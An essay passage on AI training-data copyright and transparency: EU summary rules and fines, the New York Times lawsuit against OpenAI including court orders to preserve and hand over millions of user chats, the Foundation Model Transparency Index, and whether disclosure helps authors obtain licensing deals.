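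A company that breaks the rules themselves faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That may be less than the liability it could face if it summarized its training data honestly. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case, and a 3% fine reaches that amount only for a company with at least $50 billion in annual revenue. A smaller developer that had trained on pirated books could find it cheaper to risk the fine than to name the source. However, the Commission can also evaluate a model and order changes, which makes withholding the source riskier than the fine alone suggests.

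Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a summary is complete, since they would need the training data to check it. The AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool may matter more here, because an engineer who downloaded an unlisted collection of books would know about an omission that an author could only suspect.

### What the Times says ChatGPT copied

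The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after considering a licensing deal with OpenAI (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*). Its complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles almost word for word. The *Times* also argued that AI summaries would let readers skip the newspaper, and that lost subscriptions would endanger its journalism.

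OpenAI said in January 2024 that regurgitation was a rare bug and that the *Times* had manipulated prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts from the articles. The next month, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples. The *Times* replied that it had only used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

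The number of attempts is relevant to harm. If a reader needs thousands of tries to get one article from ChatGPT, few people will cancel a subscription because of it. The number is much less relevant to whether the model memorized the articles, because text that the user did not supply came from the model regardless.

OpenAI's reply therefore left the court with the question of how often ordinary users got articles out of ChatGPT. The newspaper's experiments could not show this, and the best evidence was the users' conversations.

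### Keeping and handing over users' chats

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. The news organisations feared that OpenAI was erasing evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete, including temporary chats and chats that users deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Judge Sidney Stein, who is in charge of the case, rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

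OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The company still had to keep what it had already saved for the case and continue preserving chats from some accounts that the news organisations had identified.

The news organisations then wanted a sample of 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the relevant ones. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

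OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave at most about 2,000 that did. That low rate also shows why the plaintiffs wanted so many chats. At the same rate, a sample of 20,000 would contain at most about two relevant ones, too few to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles. But almost everyone whose chats are in a large enough sample would have no connection to the case.

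A search by OpenAI would have exposed far fewer people, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust their opponent's search, and an exact-text search would miss close paraphrases. The irrelevant chats also have some value in a fair use case, because OpenAI's argument depends partly on how many people use ChatGPT for things other than reading the news. An independent expert could have run searches that both sides agreed on, which would have exposed fewer chats without requiring the plaintiffs to rely on OpenAI's search.

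The lawsuit reduces the privacy of people who are not parties to it. Somebody who described an abusive marriage to ChatGPT in June 2025 and deleted the chat had good reason to think it would soon be gone. Keeping such chats also means that they could leak, or that a hacker, an investigator or another litigant could obtain them.

Removing names protects privacy less in conversations than in most records, because people describe themselves as they type. A chat that begins "I'm the only vet on this island and I've started drinking at work" can identify its writer without a name. The court limited who could see the sample and what they could do with it. These limits lower the risk of publication, but a stranger may still read the chat.

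Wang's orders also give developers a reason to offer more services that keep no conversations, since a company cannot hand over what it never stored. Users would gain privacy, but the company would find it harder to investigate misuse, because detecting an attacker who works slowly may require comparing weeks of requests. The publishers' use of Anthropic's guardrail logs created a similar incentive to store less.

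### Waiting for a ruling

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the *Times* and the other news organisations now assert rights in 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified for statutory damages, the ordinary minimum would be $8.1 billion and the maximum for wilful infringement $1.62 trillion. No court would award the maximum, but its size shows how poorly per-work damages suit a dispute about millions of short articles.

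Both sides have argued fair use on motions for summary judgment, which ask Stein to decide without a trial. Microsoft argued that training on books and news was fair use (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The US government supported the companies, saying that training should not expose developers to broad infringement liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organisations asked Stein not to rule that training is fair use, arguing that the companies want a world in which they can freely copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

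On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo points out that OpenAI left out the briefs supporting the news organisations. It also left out one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. The foundation thinks that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. Stein could draw the same distinction, which would let OpenAI keep its models but require it to change how ChatGPT uses current news or license that news.

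In March, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the last briefs were due on 6 November. Stein had not yet set a hearing date.

### Whether lawsuits make developers secretive

Developers publish less about their data than they did in early 2023, and a common explanation is that they fear lawsuits. The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 questions about what they disclose.

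| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Findings on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Companies met 20% of the data criteria on average |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Too little disclosure to tell which copyrighted works developers used |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Among the most opaque topics |

The 2023 scores are from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), and the 2024 finding is from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The fall in 2025 looks like a reaction to two years of lawsuits, but part of it may come from changes in how the researchers compiled the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used rewritten questions, and the researchers had to gather public information about six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, that did not submit reports. Some of the fall is real, because some companies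 stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before.

Meta's history fits the legal explanation best. In February 2023 it listed the training data sources for its first Llama model, including Books3. That July Silverman and other authors sued, and their complaint relied on the list. Days later Meta released Llama 2 with a much vaguer description of its data. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the change, though Meta's lawyers may have expected it. Internal messages released in the authors' case are more direct evidence, since they show Meta employees proposing not to disclose that the company had trained on LibGen. By 2025 Meta had fallen from first to last among the six companies that the index has scored every year.

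Other evidence suggests that competition motivates the secrecy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI regarded training data as technology and kept it secret for much the same reason as the model's size. He said this three months before authors first sued OpenAI over books, although programmers had already sued over Copilot. Companies rarely admit to hiding something illegal, so this evidence is not conclusive either.

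Developers also hide information that carries no copyright risk. Wan and colleagues found that companies are as secretive about computing power as about training data. Authors cannot sue over the number of chips in a data centre, so fear of copyright claims cannot explain that secrecy, but rivals would like to know the number. They hide their models' reasoning partly to stop rivals from copying it. Competition is therefore enough to explain much of the secrecy about data, particularly about how developers select and mix it.

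In the 2023 transparency index, Amazon, Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Inflection scored zero on data, before any of them had faced a major lawsuit over books. In 2025 IBM scored 95 overall, the index's highest score to date. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers want to know where a model's data came from. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company values transparency, not pressures common to the industry.

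Legal risk probably matters most in decisions to hide particular sources, such as a pirate library. A developer has little commercial reason to hide its use of LibGen, since every rival knows about the library and can download it for free. Nobody would sue over a formula for choosing the best tenth of the web, but a developer has a strong commercial reason to hide it. If Stein rules that training is fair use, developers may become less secretive about their sources, except for pirated copies, but they will still hide their selection formulas.

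Lawsuits are also largely why the public knows about Anthropic's seven million pirated files, Meta's use of LibGen and Suno's downloads from YouTube. Disclosure rules have achieved less so far. Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher on the 2025 index, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, not about training data. The index appeared before the Commission could enforce the rules, so the next edition will be a fairer test.

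### Whether disclosure helps authors get paid

Supporters of disclosure expect it to make licensing easier. As Jurcys and Fenwick describe the argument, creators who know that a developer used their works can enforce their rights or demand a deal. Developers would also find it harder to deny during negotiations that they had already taken the material.

Rights holders and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. One of the largest, between OpenAI and the newspaper publisher News Corp, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. But big publishers got these deals without any compulsory summary, because they could guess that developers had used their articles and could afford to sue. Individuals most need help finding out whether developers used their work, but their websites are the least likely to make the top 10% of domains. Jurcys and Fenwick report that critics similarly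 fear transparency rules will help major rights holders enforce their rights and leave individual creators out.

Even a complete list of domains would be a weak basis for setting a price. An owner would want to know how much of its work the developer used, how often the developer trained on it and how much it improved the model. The summary, as the Commission describes it, does not have to include the last two. Orr (2026) argues more broadly in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that listing what a dataset contains will not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind the dataset stay hidden.

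A summary can still help check whether a company keeps its promises. If a newspaper blocked a developer's crawler in 2024 and finds its domain in a summary covering pages collected in 2026, it has grounds for a complaint. This works only for new crawling under a declared name, but the newspaper would not have to sue to discover the crawling.

A search service would help individual authors more than a longer list. An author could submit a book's ISBN or a passage of text, and the developer, or an auditor holding a copy of the index, would say whether it was in the training data. The developer would not have to reveal its selection methods or the rest of its sources. Rivals could learn something by submitting many queries, but limiting each user's queries would slow them down.

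Some members of the European Parliament want to change the burden of proof instead. According to Jurcys and Fenwick's summary of the proposal, the law would presume infringement unless the developer was transparent enough to rebut the claim. Judge Alsup did something similar on a smaller scale when he held gaps in Anthropic's evidence against the company. Under such a general rule, developers would have a reason to keep good records, because one that deleted its list of sources would lose cases that the list might have won. The rule would also burden small developers. One that trained only on lawful data but could not document all of it might lose to an author whose work it had never used.
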